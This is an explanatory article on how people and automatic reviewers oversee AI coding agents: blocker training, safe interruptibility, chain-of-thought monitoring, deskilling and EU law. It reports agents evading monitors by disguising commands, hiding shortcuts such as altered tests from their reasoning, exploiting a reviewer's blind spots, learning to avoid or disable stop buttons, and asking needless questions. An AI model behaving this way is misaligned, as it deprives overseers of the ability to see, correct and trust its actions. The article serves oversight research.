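According to IT Brief Australia, a faster version of the system could eventually check actions before they happen. It would then prevent the upload, but it would have to rely on the first ten minutes of the session instead of the whole record. Its mistakes would also be more disruptive, since a false alarm that now takes a reviewer a few minutes would stop an agent in the middle of its work.

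## What does an agent learn from being steered?

When a programmer stops her coding agent from deleting the team's branches, the agent learns nothing lasting. The model reads her correction for the rest of the session, but its weights (the numbers, set in training, that determine its responses) stay the same. If she makes the same request in a new session, the agent may propose the same deletion. She can save the correction in the project's standing instructions, but the harness then has to supply it in every session.

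An intervention changes the agent itself only if someone uses the record of it for training. According to *Human Interventions as Labels* (Zavattari, Tommasi and Prencipe, 2026), developers today discard most interventions or at best replay them as training data. Developers can use the record to train a program to imitate the supervisor or to train the agent to need less supervision.

### A program that learned to block

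Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017), in *Trial without Error*, tried the first approach on three Atari games. Their agents used reinforcement learning, trying actions and adjusting to the rewards and penalties that followed. Such an agent normally has to make a mistake before it can learn to avoid it, but the researchers wanted theirs to learn the games without ever making certain mistakes, which they called catastrophes.

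For the first 4.5 hours, one of the researchers watched a slowed-down game. Whenever the agent chose a catastrophic move, the researcher substituted a safe one and the agent received a penalty. The team then trained a small neural network, the Blocker, to imitate the researcher's decisions. It took over for the remaining 12 to 24 hours, with the game running at full speed.

In Pong, the catastrophe was moving the paddle too close to the bottom of the screen, and in Space Invaders it was shooting the agent's own barriers. The Blocker prevented every catastrophe in both games, whereas agents without oversight caused more than ten thousand in each. The Pong Blocker also worked on agents it had not been trained with, including one that had earlier received rewards for entering the forbidden zone.

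Road Runner was harder. The catastrophe was losing a life on the first level, but an agent could score more by dying at the right moment and replaying part of that level. An early Blocker stopped the usual way of doing this. After 16 million frames, the agent learned to wait in the top right corner for the Coyote to kill it. The Blocker had presumably seen too few examples from that part of the screen, and the death rate rose almost to that of an agent with no oversight.

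The researchers then spent 20 minutes correcting wrong labels among the 20,000 training frames. The retrained Blocker allowed one death per 10,000 frames, compared with one per 500 before the corrections and one per 200 with no oversight. It therefore prevented about 98% of the deaths, and much of that improvement came from correcting a few human labeling mistakes.

The agents also still needed the Blocker after training. When Saunders and colleagues penalised catastrophes but stopped blocking them, the agents kept causing them at a low rate. In Pong, this happened because an agent that had learned to avoid the forbidden zone stopped getting penalties there, and further training gradually overwrote what it had learned. Even a skilled Pong agent attempted a catastrophe about once in 80 games, compared with about once in 330 when its learning was switched off.

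### Why good behaviour is expensive to learn from

Saunders and colleagues estimated the human time needed to train a Blocker as

time per observation × observations per catastrophe × catastrophes needed

For Pong, a person took 0.8 seconds per observation, one observation in 166 was a catastrophe, and the Blocker needed 120 examples of catastrophes, so collecting them took about 4.4 hours. Once the agent had learned to avoid the forbidden zone, only about one observation in 100,000 was a catastrophe, and collecting 120 examples would take 110 days of watching around the clock. For Montezuma's Revenge, where an agent might need 100 million frames to find all the dangerous ledges, the researchers estimated at least a year.

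The same formula gives a rough estimate of the human time needed to oversee a coding agent. Suppose one action in 1,000 is harmful and a person needs ten seconds to judge each action. The person would need about 333 hours to see 120 harmful actions. If they caught only 13.6% of them, as the testers in Anthropic's experiment did, the record would contain about 16 correct blocks and 104 harmful actions marked as safe. A program that imitated this record well would learn to approve most harmful actions.

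Reviewers such as Claude Code's avoid most of this labour because they start from a language model that can already recognise many destructive commands from written instructions. The lesson from Road Runner still matters when a company trains an agent under a fixed reviewer. Over millions of attempts, the agent may find whatever the reviewer misses, without anyone intending this.

### Learning to avoid the stop button

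An agent that learns while people interrupt it may also learn about the interruptions. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) illustrates this with a warehouse robot that can sort boxes indoors or do the more valuable job of carrying boxes in from outside. When it rains, a person stops the robot and takes it back indoors. The owner still wants it to go outside on dry days, but the robot may learn that going outside is less worthwhile because it sometimes gets stopped there.

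Whether it does depends on the learning rule. Many reinforcement learners estimate the long-run value of each action in each situation and update the estimate after every step. Two textbook methods differ in how they value the next situation:

Sarsa: new estimate = reward + *γ* × value of the action taken next

Q-learning: new estimate = reward + *γ* × value of the best action available next

Here *γ* is a number up to 1 that makes later rewards count for less. (In practice, each update moves the old estimate only part of the way.)

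Suppose, with invented numbers, that sorting is worth 0.6, carrying a box is worth 1, being taken back indoors is worth 0, and it rains half the time. Ignoring *γ*, Sarsa gives going outside a value of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5, because it averages over what happens next, including the interruptions. This is less than the 0.6 for sorting, so the robot stays indoors. Q-learning gives going outside a value of 1, because carrying a box is the best thing the robot could do there. The robot therefore keeps going out, and the person fetches it whenever it rains.

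If the Sarsa robot could disable the stop button, it would have a reason to do that too, since an uninterrupted trip is worth 1. A learner can also learn to seek interruptions if the person who stops it usually leaves it somewhere rewarding.

Orseau and Armstrong call an agent safely interruptible if, in the long run, it learns to behave as it would have if nobody had ever interrupted it. They proved that Q-learning has this property but Sarsa does not. Sarsa gains it with a small change, which is to update using the action that the agent's own policy would have chosen next instead of the one the person imposed. They also showed that an idealised agent that no real computer could run can be made safely interruptible in a broad class of predictable environments.

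The proof for Q-learning assumes that the agent can distinguish a finite number of situations and keeps trying every action in each of them. Interruptions must therefore sometimes fail to take effect, with a probability that shrinks slowly enough for the agent to keep learning. This is tolerable when the danger is a robot getting wet, but not when the agent would occasionally have to delete a team's only copy of its work to learn the value of doing so. The guarantee also describes behaviour after unlimited learning, and an agent could do a lot of harm while it is still learning.

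Safe interruptibility also only makes the agent indifferent to the button. The agent has no reason to disable or protect it, so if the quickest way to finish a task happens to disconnect the button, nothing in the learning rule prevents that.

Developers commonly train language-model agents with methods that score each run as it actually unfolded. In this respect, the methods are more like Sarsa. Suppose a reviewer blocks a deletion, the task stays unfinished and the run gets a low score. Training then makes whatever led to the block less likely, which could be the deletion itself or the plain wording that let the reviewer recognise it. OpenAI has caught agents disguising commands to get past monitors, although that alone doesn't show how they learned to do it.

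### When the interruption is the lesson

A supervisor often wants the agent to learn from an interruption. If she stops it from deleting a colleague's branch, ignoring her would waste a useful correction. Several robotics methods build on this idea. *UniIntervene++* (2026) describes one, RLIF, which counts the moment a person takes control as a negative reward. The person doesn't need to demonstrate a good solution, because taking over already signals that something was going wrong. Another method, HIL-SERL, also keeps the person's corrective movements as examples for the robot to learn from.

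RLIF is designed to teach the robot to avoid interruptions, which is what Orseau and Armstrong wanted to prevent. Which approach is right depends on why the person stepped in. The robot should learn nothing when someone fetches it from the warehouse because of the weather, but it should learn a lot when someone grabs its arm as it is about to crush a box. If the record contains only the time of each takeover, the two cases are indistinguishable, and a robot trained on it would learn to avoid both.

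These methods usually require a person to watch the robot throughout training. *UniIntervene++* gives that job to a second learning program, which decides when to take over, what to do and when to return control. A person can still take over as a last resort. The second program learns at the same time as the robot, so the robot's training increasingly depends on that program's decisions about when the robot needs help.

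### Tracing needless questions inside the model

Interventions can also help researchers find the part of a model that caused a mistake. Zavattari and colleagues did this for agents that ask unnecessary questions. In a typical test, the user says "Ship the Sam draft now" and only one of the three items in the workspace is a draft for Sam, so an agent that asks which draft she means wastes her time. Each test was paired with another that used the same request but changed the items so that the question was reasonable.

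The paper reports that models asked needless questions on 82–93% of unambiguous requests, but that range fits only four of the five models studied. The fifth, Phi-4, asked on about 36%. These rates are weak evidence about agents in general, because the researchers screened 13 families of small models and kept only those that sometimes asked and sometimes acted on clear requests.

A fixed rule made the interventions in place of a human supervisor. It had access to the item each request referred to, so it could always determine whether a question was needed. Two people, one of them the lead researcher, judged samples of the same cases and agreed with the rule almost every time. Real supervisors make mistakes and change their minds, so their records would be noisier.

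Zavattari and colleagues recorded each model's internal activity just before it answered, and looked for a pattern that distinguished needless questions from direct actions. They then shifted the activity along that pattern, well past the usual level for acting. This turned 72% to 100% of needless questions in new cases into actions, depending on the model. Shifting it only to the usual level turned 12% to 20% into actions in four of the models. Shifts in random directions changed almost nothing.

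In four of the models, the internal activity also showed that the request was clear, even when the agent asked for clarification. The researchers altered this signal in two models, and the agent's choice hardly changed. Better training in spotting ambiguity would probably not have helped these models, because they already detected it but didn't use the result.

A control tested on Qwen2.5-3B made the shift only when the model registered a clear request but was about to ask anyway. Over 600 new tests, mistakes fell from 272 to 57. Simply instructing the model not to ask unnecessary questions made the supervisor intervene more often. With the control, however, the agent acted on ambiguous requests without asking 28 times out of about 300, up from 19. If the action is a deletion, those nine extra cases could easily matter more than the 215 mistakes avoided.

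The researchers then tried to make the change permanent by training on the rule's corrections. One version adjusted only the layers of the model where the shift had worked, and the other adjusted all of them. To pass, a trained model had to need at most half as many interventions, cut the simulated supervisor's workload by at least half, lose no more than ten of about 100 justified questions, and keep its general abilities. The table gives the number of training runs that passed:

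| Model | Only the relevant layers | All layers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0 of 1 | 1 of 1 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 0 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| Phi-4 | 1 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

Ordinary training on all layers passed 9 times out of 13, and the targeted version passed 4 times. Models that failed typically learned too broad a lesson. After targeted training, for example, Gemma never asked questions, even when the request was ambiguous. Two rules written in advance to predict which version would work on a new model both failed.

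Training is also sometimes the wrong remedy. The researchers first planned to study agents that asked a reasonable question, received the answer and then asked again, which happened in 45% to 67% of tests. They found that the harness, the program around the model, was leaving the model's earlier question out of its input. When they fixed that, the repeated questions disappeared in both models they retested. Training the model to ask less would have hidden the fault in the harness and might have made the agent worse at asking when it should.

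### Penalising what the agent writes

Many supervisors read an agent's written reasoning, the notes a model produces before it acts, and may be tempted to use it as a training signal by penalising any run whose reasoning mentions something bad. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes how Google did this by accident when a penalty for taking shortcuts also applied to the model's reasoning. A shortcut here means scoring well without doing the task properly, such as by changing a test so that faulty code passes.

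Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026), gives figures from a small training run that was not part of any released model. Over the run, words associated with shortcuts became 61% less common in the model's reasoning, but signs of shortcuts in its solutions became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

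If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, every 100 at the start, 11 of them silent, became 126 at the end, 46 of them silent. A supervisor who searched the reasoning for suspicious words would have seen a large improvement while the number of silent shortcuts quadrupled.

In a comparable run where the penalty no longer reached the reasoning, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often at the end as at the start. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the model to stop mentioning them in the other run, though it comes from only one small pair of runs. Google cites the case as a reason not to penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

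OpenAI had tried such a penalty on purpose. *CoT Monitoring*, published in March 2025, reports that a weaker model, GPT-4o, could detect cheating on coding tasks by reading a stronger model's reasoning. Adding GPT-4o's verdicts to the training reward produced more capable and better-behaved agents under light training pressure. Under heavier pressure, the agents learned to keep their intentions out of the reasoning and went on cheating.

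Avoiding direct penalties may not be enough to keep the reasoning informative. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki, 2026) reports that reinforcement learning can increase a model's control over what it writes in its reasoning, and that better base models can do more without writing anything down. Both abilities make it easier for a model to hide things, though neither proves that it does. OpenAI expects models to become harder to monitor through their written reasoning as they improve.

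A company that finds a problem through an agent's reasoning can stop the run, or look for the cause in the training tasks and fix it there. Either way, the reasoning remains a fairly independent source of evidence. If the company instead trains the agent directly against the alerts, the agent may stop triggering them while the behaviour continues.

### Training on tired approvals

A company might also use approvals as training data, treating an approved plan as a good one and training its agent to produce more like it. Mitchell and colleagues argue that this could create a feedback loop. A tired user approves plans that are fluent and easy to skim. If training rewards those approvals, later plans sound more confident and leave out more detail, which makes them harder to examine properly. Approval then becomes even weaker evidence that a plan is good.

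An agent might describe the same job as "delete 23 branches from the team's server" or as "tidy up stale branches". The programmer is more likely to object to the first description. If approval is the reward, training favours the second, although nobody at the company intended to make the agent evasive.

Mitchell and colleagues add that an agent might learn which failures its user is unlikely to notice, and confine its errors to those. Anyone who trains on approvals would have trouble detecting this, because the approval rate would rise whether the agent made fewer errors or just less noticeable ones.

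This argument comes from a position paper, which calls the loop "potential". The paper does not compare an agent trained on tired people's approvals with one trained on careful people's. Its indirect support includes research showing that users prefer more flattering models. The first step of the argument is fairly well supported, since the testers in Anthropic's experiment approved 86% of clearly dangerous commands. How much a real training process would amplify such errors is unknown, and depends on how much weight the company gives to approvals compared with other signals, such as whether the code works.

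Training the agent on an automatic reviewer's approvals instead of people's would avoid the problem of tired reviewers, but the agent could learn to exploit the automatic reviewer's errors, as the Road Runner agent did. Mitchell and colleagues suggest checking approvals against an independent measure of how carefully people are reviewing. For instance, a company could plant a known error among the plans it shows each reviewer and, if the reviewer misses it, leave that session's approvals out of the training data.

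## Does automatic steering weaken people's control?

A programmer whose agent has been working for three hours can still stop it by pressing Escape. But if she doesn't know what it has changed, she can't tell whether she should. To control an agent, a person has to know what it is doing and have a way to redirect it, the skill to choose a better course, and the authority to insist on that course.

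Automatic steering can weaken some parts of a person's control and leave others unchanged. When an automatic reviewer takes over a user's approval prompts, she can still interrupt the agent with the Escape key, but she sees fewer of its actions, and after a year she may be worse at judging them. She may also lose some authority, since Codex's reviewer can refuse an action that she has approved.

### The ironies of automation

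The classic argument that automation weakens control comes from *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a paper mostly about industrial plants. Designers automate a plant partly because they think its operators are unreliable, and then leave the operators the tasks the designers couldn't automate. Those tasks are usually watching the automatic system and taking over when it fails, and automation makes people worse at both.

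An operator who is out of practice tends to overshoot when moving a process to a new setting and then has to correct, where an experienced one would need only a few smooth adjustments. Yet operators usually have to take over when something has gone wrong, which calls for more skill than normal operation. Their knowledge fades too, because people remember best what they use often, and they learn how a process behaves mainly by acting on it and seeing the results. Bainbridge reported concern that the automated plants of the time relied on former manual operators, whose skills the next generation would never acquire. Supervision of coding agents is in a similar position, since most supervisors learned to program before agents could do much of the work.

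Operators also need to know the current state of the process. Some came to the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. A programmer who interrupts an agent after two hundred steps may need as long to catch up.

Watching is no easier. Bainbridge cites research showing that even highly motivated people can't keep their attention on a display where little happens for more than about half an hour. An alarm can replace the watching, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm breaks. If a company automates decisions because the machine decides better than its operators, they can't check each decision as it happens and can only judge whether the results look acceptable. Asking people to recheck every decision by Claude Code's reviewer would have the same problem, since the reviewer caught far more dangerous commands than people did in Anthropic's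 experiment.

In *Situation Awareness and the Future of Automation*, Endsley describes an "automation conundrum": the more automation a system has, and the more reliable it is, the less likely its overseers are to notice critical information and be able to take over.

A system can become safer even as its overseers get worse. Suppose an agent makes ten harmful errors in 1,000 actions and its user catches half, so five get through. A better agent makes only one, but its user has stopped paying attention and catches a tenth of the errors, so on average 0.9 get through. She suffers less harm even though she has less control. But if something unfamiliar, such as a new kind of attack, pushes the error rate back up to ten in 1,000 and she still catches only a tenth, nine errors get through, almost twice as many as with the worse agent and the more attentive user.

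### What happens when the automation fails

A person who has stopped taking part in a task struggles to take it back, which psychologists call the out-of-the-loop problem. Endsley and Kiris studied it in 1995 using a navigation task in which people had help from an expert system, a program that gives advice from stored rules. *The out-of-the-loop performance problem and level of control in automation* links slower decisions after the program failed to a poorer grasp of the situation.

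Kaber and Endsley (1997), in *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation*, compared ten levels of automation in a simple computer game. Thirty students had to eliminate coloured boxes before the boxes reached the centre of a screen. Nobody could eliminate every box, so the order mattered. At the lowest level, the students did everything by hand. At the others, the computer carried out their choices, helped to plan, chose the plan or ran the whole game. Each student played four ten-minute rounds. In two rounds, the automation failed three times, for a minute each time, and the student had to play by hand. In the other two, the researchers froze the game three times and asked the student about it.

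The students missed the most boxes when playing entirely by hand, so automation helped while it worked. But those who had lined up boxes in advance for the computer to process took longer to regain control after the automation failed, and then handled fewer boxes. Kaber and Endsley think these students were concentrating on future boxes and overlooked the present state of the game. A programmer who queues ten jobs for an agent may have the same trouble when the third one fails.

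Students understood the game better, however, when the computer helped choose the plan or chose it alone, even when it ran everything. They knew more about which boxes mattered and what they had finished, probably because they had less to do. At one level, the computer chose between plans that it and the student had drawn up. Students at that level understood the game relatively well but recovered poorly from failures, so a person can know what is happening and still be slow to take over.

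This small experiment, with students playing for 40 minutes, can show how automation redirects attention, but not whether skills fade over months. Kaber and Endsley recommend intermediate levels of automation, which keep the person involved. The later paper *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* notes that few studies had tested this systematically and that their results were mixed. A designer therefore can't assume that a user who still clicks "approve" can still take over.

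### Do people lose the skill to supervise?

Mitchell and colleagues argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". Good supervision requires critical thinking, vigilance and knowledge of the task. People who delegate their work to AI get less practice at this, because they spend less time looking for evidence, comparing explanations and building up knowledge. The cause is delegating the work rather than overseeing it, so a programmer who tests her agent's code thoroughly may stay in good practice.

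Much of Mitchell and colleagues' evidence is indirect. They cite a study in which people who wrote essays with a language model had lower connectivity between brain regions. That might only mean that people think less about an essay when they have help, and it doesn't show that they have lost the ability to write one. They also report that experienced developers treat an agent's plan as a faithful account of what it will do, and assume that code is correct if it passes its tests. These shortcuts are risky, but developers who take them may still know how to do a proper review. Mitchell and colleagues call for more research on how such effects develop in practice.

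Stronger evidence comes from medicine. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) studied experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find adenomas, bowel growths that can turn into cancer. It looked only at colonoscopies the doctors did without AI. They found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients in the three months before the centres introduced AI, and in 22.4% of 648 patients in the three months afterwards.

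Chance is unlikely to explain a drop of six percentage points. But the researchers didn't assign doctors to use AI at random, and the patients or the doctors' workload may have changed too. The task is fairly similar to supervising an agent, because the doctors had to spot something rare and important on a screen. The AI only pointed out possible growths, though, while a coding agent does most of the work itself.

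Programmers may use AI more than those doctors did. Anthropic reports that Claude Code's users spend an average of 20 hours a week with it. Nobody has shown that this reduces their ability to find faults in code, though the Polish result makes it a reasonable worry. Beginners may be at greater risk, since they might never acquire the skill. Mitchell and colleagues say that experts also rely too much on AI when they work slightly outside their own field, for example when an experienced developer has an agent write in an unfamiliar programming language.

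### Corrections that users never see

Some automatic steering also reduces what people know about their agents. Wink, Meta's system for correcting coding agents, adds guidance that the agent reads but the engineer doesn't see. Nanda and colleagues report a test in which Wink found about 630 problems in 759 runs, an average of nearly one per run, although many runs presumably had none.

An engineer who can't see these corrections doesn't learn what her agent does badly. Suppose it keeps breaking a rule in her project's standing instructions because the rule is ambiguous. If Wink corrects the agent every time, she won't find out that she should rewrite the rule. An agent's weaknesses also change with the model. Meta found that agents failed to follow instructions in 18.7% of runs with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 13.2% with Claude Opus 4.5, but got stuck in loops in 2.2% of runs with Sonnet and 3.6%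 with Opus. An engineer who switched from Sonnet to Opus would have good reason to watch for loops, but she might not know it if Wink kept stopping them.

She also can't overrule a mistaken correction. If Wink misinterprets her request and tells the agent to leave alone a file she wanted changed, the agent may follow an instruction she neither wrote nor saw. When she finds the file unchanged, she will probably blame the agent or her own wording.

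Bainbridge warned that automatic control can "camouflage" a fault by compensating for it until the fault is too large to control. Kaber and Endsley give the example of a Boeing 747 whose autopilot made up for a failing engine. The pilot didn't notice until the autopilot could no longer compensate, and the plane fell thousands of feet before the crew recovered it.

People find it especially hard to notice when automation quietly stops working. MITRE's *Lessons Lost*, a review of research on how people detect failures, describes an experiment in which pilots missed 39 of 216 failures where the autopilot stopped controlling the plane, but only 5 of 216 where it slowly steered the plane off course. Without a warning light, the pilots took an average of 16 seconds to detect the first kind of failure and 7 seconds to detect the second. They missed fewer failures when they had the light.

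Nanda and colleagues didn't measure how well engineers understood what their agents were doing, but they noticed that a correction sometimes made an agent stop and ask the user before continuing. They considered the extra exchange "not ideal", even though the correction was justified. If a company judges its supervising program by how rarely users have to get involved, the program can score well by keeping them uninformed.

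### The case that automation strengthens control

Automatic steering could also give people more control by sparing them routine decisions so that they can concentrate on plans and exceptions. Claude Code users reject plans far more often than permission requests, which suggests that they have more to contribute to plans.

Bainbridge cites evidence on both sides of this question. In one study, pilots using an autopilot reported planning more deeply when the aircraft itself had an emergency, perhaps because the autopilot freed them to think. They planned less deeply when conditions outside the plane were abnormal, presumably because the autopilot was handling those conditions. If programmers behave similarly, an automatic reviewer of commands would free them to think about design, but they would pay less attention to commands. That could be worthwhile, because people catch few dangerous commands.

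But people don't always use the help as designers intend. In another study that Bainbridge cites, people left most of the work to a computer when they had little to do, but often overrode it when they were busy. A third study found that a computer's help made performance worse, because people still made every decision themselves and then had to check the computer's decisions too.

The best evidence on how people's supervision of coding agents changes comes from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), published in February. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* summarises the main figures:

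| | New users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions in which they approve every action automatically | about 20% | over 40% |
| Turns in which they interrupt the agent | about 5% | about 9% |

Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy. New users approve actions one at a time, so they can correct the agent by refusing one and seldom need to interrupt it. Experienced users let it run and step in when something goes wrong.

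Simple arithmetic supports this interpretation. Suppose users interrupt 1% of turns in sessions where they approve actions by hand and 21% in automatic sessions, and both kinds of session have the same number of turns. If the share of automatic sessions rises from 20% to 40%, the overall interruption rate rises from 5% to 9%. Users would have changed how they supervise without becoming more watchful in either kind of session.

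The figures are therefore consistent with good supervision, but they don't show whether users interrupt at the right moments or how many errors they miss. Experienced users may interrupt more because they set harder tasks, or because an agent that runs unchecked makes more mistakes. They also differ from new users in other ways. The figures on automatic approval cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by February averaged about five a day. People who distrusted the agent had probably stopped using it long before they reached 750 sessions.

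Manual approval was the default at the time, and Anthropic notes that some users may just have been changing the settings to suit themselves. Claude Code's automatic reviewer didn't exist until March, so the figures show how people behave when they give up approval prompts, but not when a program takes over the approvals. A better test would be to plant an error in both kinds of session and count how many users catch it.

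### Will the problem solve itself?

Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that the effects on people's thinking are modest and will shrink as users adapt, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine only returns results for the user to judge, while an agent acts, and the user is expected to authorise a plan already under way. They also argue that agents are improving too fast for people to adapt.

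The objection that people will adapt is partly right, because there is little evidence of lasting harm to people who supervise agents. But people adapt well only when they find out about their mistakes. A programmer who approves a dangerous command that happens to do no damage concludes that approving it was fine. In the coding experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants who missed a hidden defect were usually confident in their work. When mistakes go unnoticed, users may adapt by paying less attention. The speed of AI progress is a weaker reply to the objection, since people can learn a new tool within weeks.

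Mitchell and colleagues partly accept another objection, that better explanations, records and displays will solve the problem. But they point out that users seldom study explanations closely, and that an explanation can be wrong or make people trust an agent too much. Even with better tools, shifts could still be exhausting and the job could still go to someone who doesn't understand it.

Better tools can help people a great deal, as they did when Hossain and colleagues showed them how the steps behind a request were connected. But a tool that helps people understand what is happening may not preserve their skill. Bainbridge wondered whether operators would learn less from a display so clear that they didn't have to think about it.

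The boldest objection is that oversight will become unnecessary once AI systems reliably do what people want. Mitchell and colleagues reply that nobody has built such systems, that safety rules still require oversight, and that when an agent serves many users, some of their needs will conflict. They also doubt that training on users' preferences will produce such systems, because users often prefer fluent, confident answers that discourage them from checking.

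The point about safety rules shows that companies must provide oversight, but not that the oversight works. The point about users' needs is stronger. Even an agent with perfect intentions may not know that a branch belongs to a colleague on leave, or which of two reasonable designs the programmer would prefer. If alignment improves, people will probably need to spend less time looking for sabotage and recklessness, but they will still have to tell the agent what they want.

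### Keeping supervisors able to supervise

Mitchell and colleagues list more than twenty remedies, drawn mostly from research on other kinds of automation. They haven't tested these remedies on people who supervise agents, and the evidence varies a lot from one to another.

A company can add known errors to an agent's output and see whether the reviewer catches them. Anthropic used this method in its experiment with approval prompts. Airports do something similar when they add images of fake weapons to X-rays of real bags.

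It is less clear that planted errors make people more careful. In the small study by Dissanayake and colleagues, the caution that followed a visible failure seemed to wear off after one correct task, so a planted error might increase attention only briefly. Bainbridge warned against artificially increasing a computer's failures, because operators would stop trusting it. Suppose a company adds 20 fake errors to 1,000 actions that contain one real error. Almost every error a reviewer finds will be a test, and she may start to treat the real one as a test too. Telling her immediately which errors were fake would help her judge the agent fairly.

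Planted errors also give only a rough measure of one person's performance. If someone catches 12 out of 20, their true catch rate could plausibly be from 36% to 81%. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that this monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, and that an employer could use the results to evaluate staff.

Before the programmer sees which branches the agent wants to delete, she could write down which ones she would delete. This counters anchoring, the tendency to agree with an answer one has already seen. In tests with AI systems that give advice, people followed wrong advice less often when they had to commit to their own answer first. Mitchell and colleagues caution that users may dislike systems that reduce overreliance. Writing down an answer first also takes too long for routine commands, so it suits plans and a few serious decisions.

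**Reviewing in batches.** The agent can finish a coherent piece of work and show all the changes together, which is how programmers already review pull requests. Batches might help reviewers notice harmful combinations, since Hossain and colleagues found an improvement when people could see the connections between steps, but that experiment didn't test batches. This method suits only work that the programmer can undo.

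Rotating people between tasks, or between work with and without AI, should reduce tiredness. But tiredness explained few of the misses in Anthropic's experiment, so rotation may help more by preserving skill, if people spend part of their time doing the work themselves.

Bainbridge similarly recommended letting operators run the plant by hand for a short period in each shift, or training them on a simulator if manual control was too dangerous. Operators at one automated plant did this without being asked, switching to manual control at night unless managers were present. A simulator can't reproduce faults that nobody has foreseen, so Bainbridge argued that training must teach general strategies instead of specific responses. Operators of the most reliable systems may need the most training because they get the least practice on the job.

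The Polish doctors still did some examinations without AI after their centres introduced it, yet they found fewer adenomas in those examinations than before, which suggests that some practice may not be enough. They might have kept their skills better if someone had regularly told them what they had missed. A programmer could practise this way by looking for faults in old code by hand and comparing her list with the faults her team later discovered.

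A company could also keep a record of automatic interventions and let users read it. Claude Code already lists recent blocks, but a list does little good if nobody reads it. Bainbridge noted that operators who had to keep a log could write down numbers without noticing what they were. Alerting users to each of Wink's corrections instead would bring back many of the interruptions that Meta wanted to avoid.

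Wink could instead show a small count of corrections, with the details one click away, and alert the engineer only when the agent ignores a correction or a correction changes the scope of her request. Among the runs Meta examined in which the agent didn't recover, the most common reason was that it ignored the correction (37%). A weekly summary might be the most useful part, because if the engineer learned that Wink had corrected the same misunderstanding fourteen times, she could rewrite the instruction that caused it. The pilots' warning light is evidence that a simple signal can help people notice a failure they might otherwise miss, but Meta's experiment didn't test whether showing corrections would help engineers supervise their agents.

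## Who is responsible when a machine does the supervising?

If a programmer approves a command that deletes the wrong branches, the decision is clearly hers, even if she barely read the prompt. Responsibility is less clear when an automatic reviewer approves the command. It could lie with the programmer who set the task, the manager who turned the reviewer on, or the company that sells it. Anthropic warns that auto mode does not guarantee safety, which suggests that it expects customers to carry much of the risk.

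European law answers part of the question, though mainly for decisions about people and not for changes to code.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Under Article 14 of the EU AI Act, a company that builds an AI system the Act classes as high-risk must design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it runs. The overseers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, interpret its output correctly, and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine. They must also be able to disregard or reverse the output in any particular case, and to stop the system in a safe state. The article sets no minimum for how many errors they must catch.

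Article 26 also requires the organisation that uses the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

The EU's AI Act classifies systems by their use, so it has no special category for agents. The high-risk uses listed by PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act* include biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, law enforcement and border management. An agent that screens job applicants would normally be high-risk, while one that tidies up code branches normally wouldn't be. Under Article 25, a company that puts a general-purpose agent to a high-risk use can take on the builder's duties as well as the user's.

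These rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amendment that entered into force on 27 July postponed them (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). The new date for the listed uses is 2 December 2027, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. AI that serves as a safety component in products already covered by EU safety law has until 2 August 2028. So no company has to comply with Article 14 yet.

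### Article 22 of the GDPR

The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, has applied since 2018. Its Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly serious effects on them. Automatic rejection of a loan or job application is the standard example. The law allows exceptions when the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by another law, or based on the person's explicit consent. In the contract and consent cases, the person can still demand that a human step in, and can contest the decision.

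A company might try to avoid Article 22 by having an employee click "confirm" on every decision. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) quotes regulators who tried to close this loophole. European data protection authorities wrote in 2018 that oversight must be "meaningful, rather than just a token gesture", and the UK's regulator wrote in 2020 that rubber-stamping doesn't count. The person must have the competence and authority to overrule the system, and must consider all the relevant information.

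Some of this guidance also treats very rare disagreement between the overseer and the system as a sign that the process is really automatic. That is a weak test by itself, because even a perfect overseer would rarely disagree with an accurate system.

In the SCHUFA case in December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a credit agency's score can itself be an automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR if a lender draws strongly on it. Having a person make the final decision therefore doesn't exempt the process from Article 22 if the score largely determines what that person does.

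### Could an automatic reviewer satisfy either law?

Suppose a company's agent rejects 800 of 1,000 job applicants. A second model reviews the rejections, approves 780 and escalates 20 to a recruiter.

Under the GDPR, the 780 decisions are still automated even with the second model, because two programs in a row are still automated processing. The company would need one of the exceptions in Article 22. The other 20 decisions could fall outside the article if the recruiter really considers them. She could also confirm all 800 herself, but at two minutes each that would take almost 27 hours. If she finished in four hours, she would have spent 18 seconds on each applicant, which a regulator could easily call a token gesture.

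Article 14 allows more automatic review because it doesn't require a person to approve every output. But the overseers must be people, and a recruiter can't reverse a rejection she never hears about. She would have a stronger case that her oversight was effective if she could see all 800 rejections with the reasons, check a sample, reverse any of them, and stop the agent before the letters went out. Courts haven't yet tested this reading.

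Codex's reviewer can refuse an action that the user has approved. This probably doesn't conflict with the power to override, because Article 14 protects a person's power to reject a system's output and to stop the system, not a power to make it act.

### Green's argument against relying on human oversight

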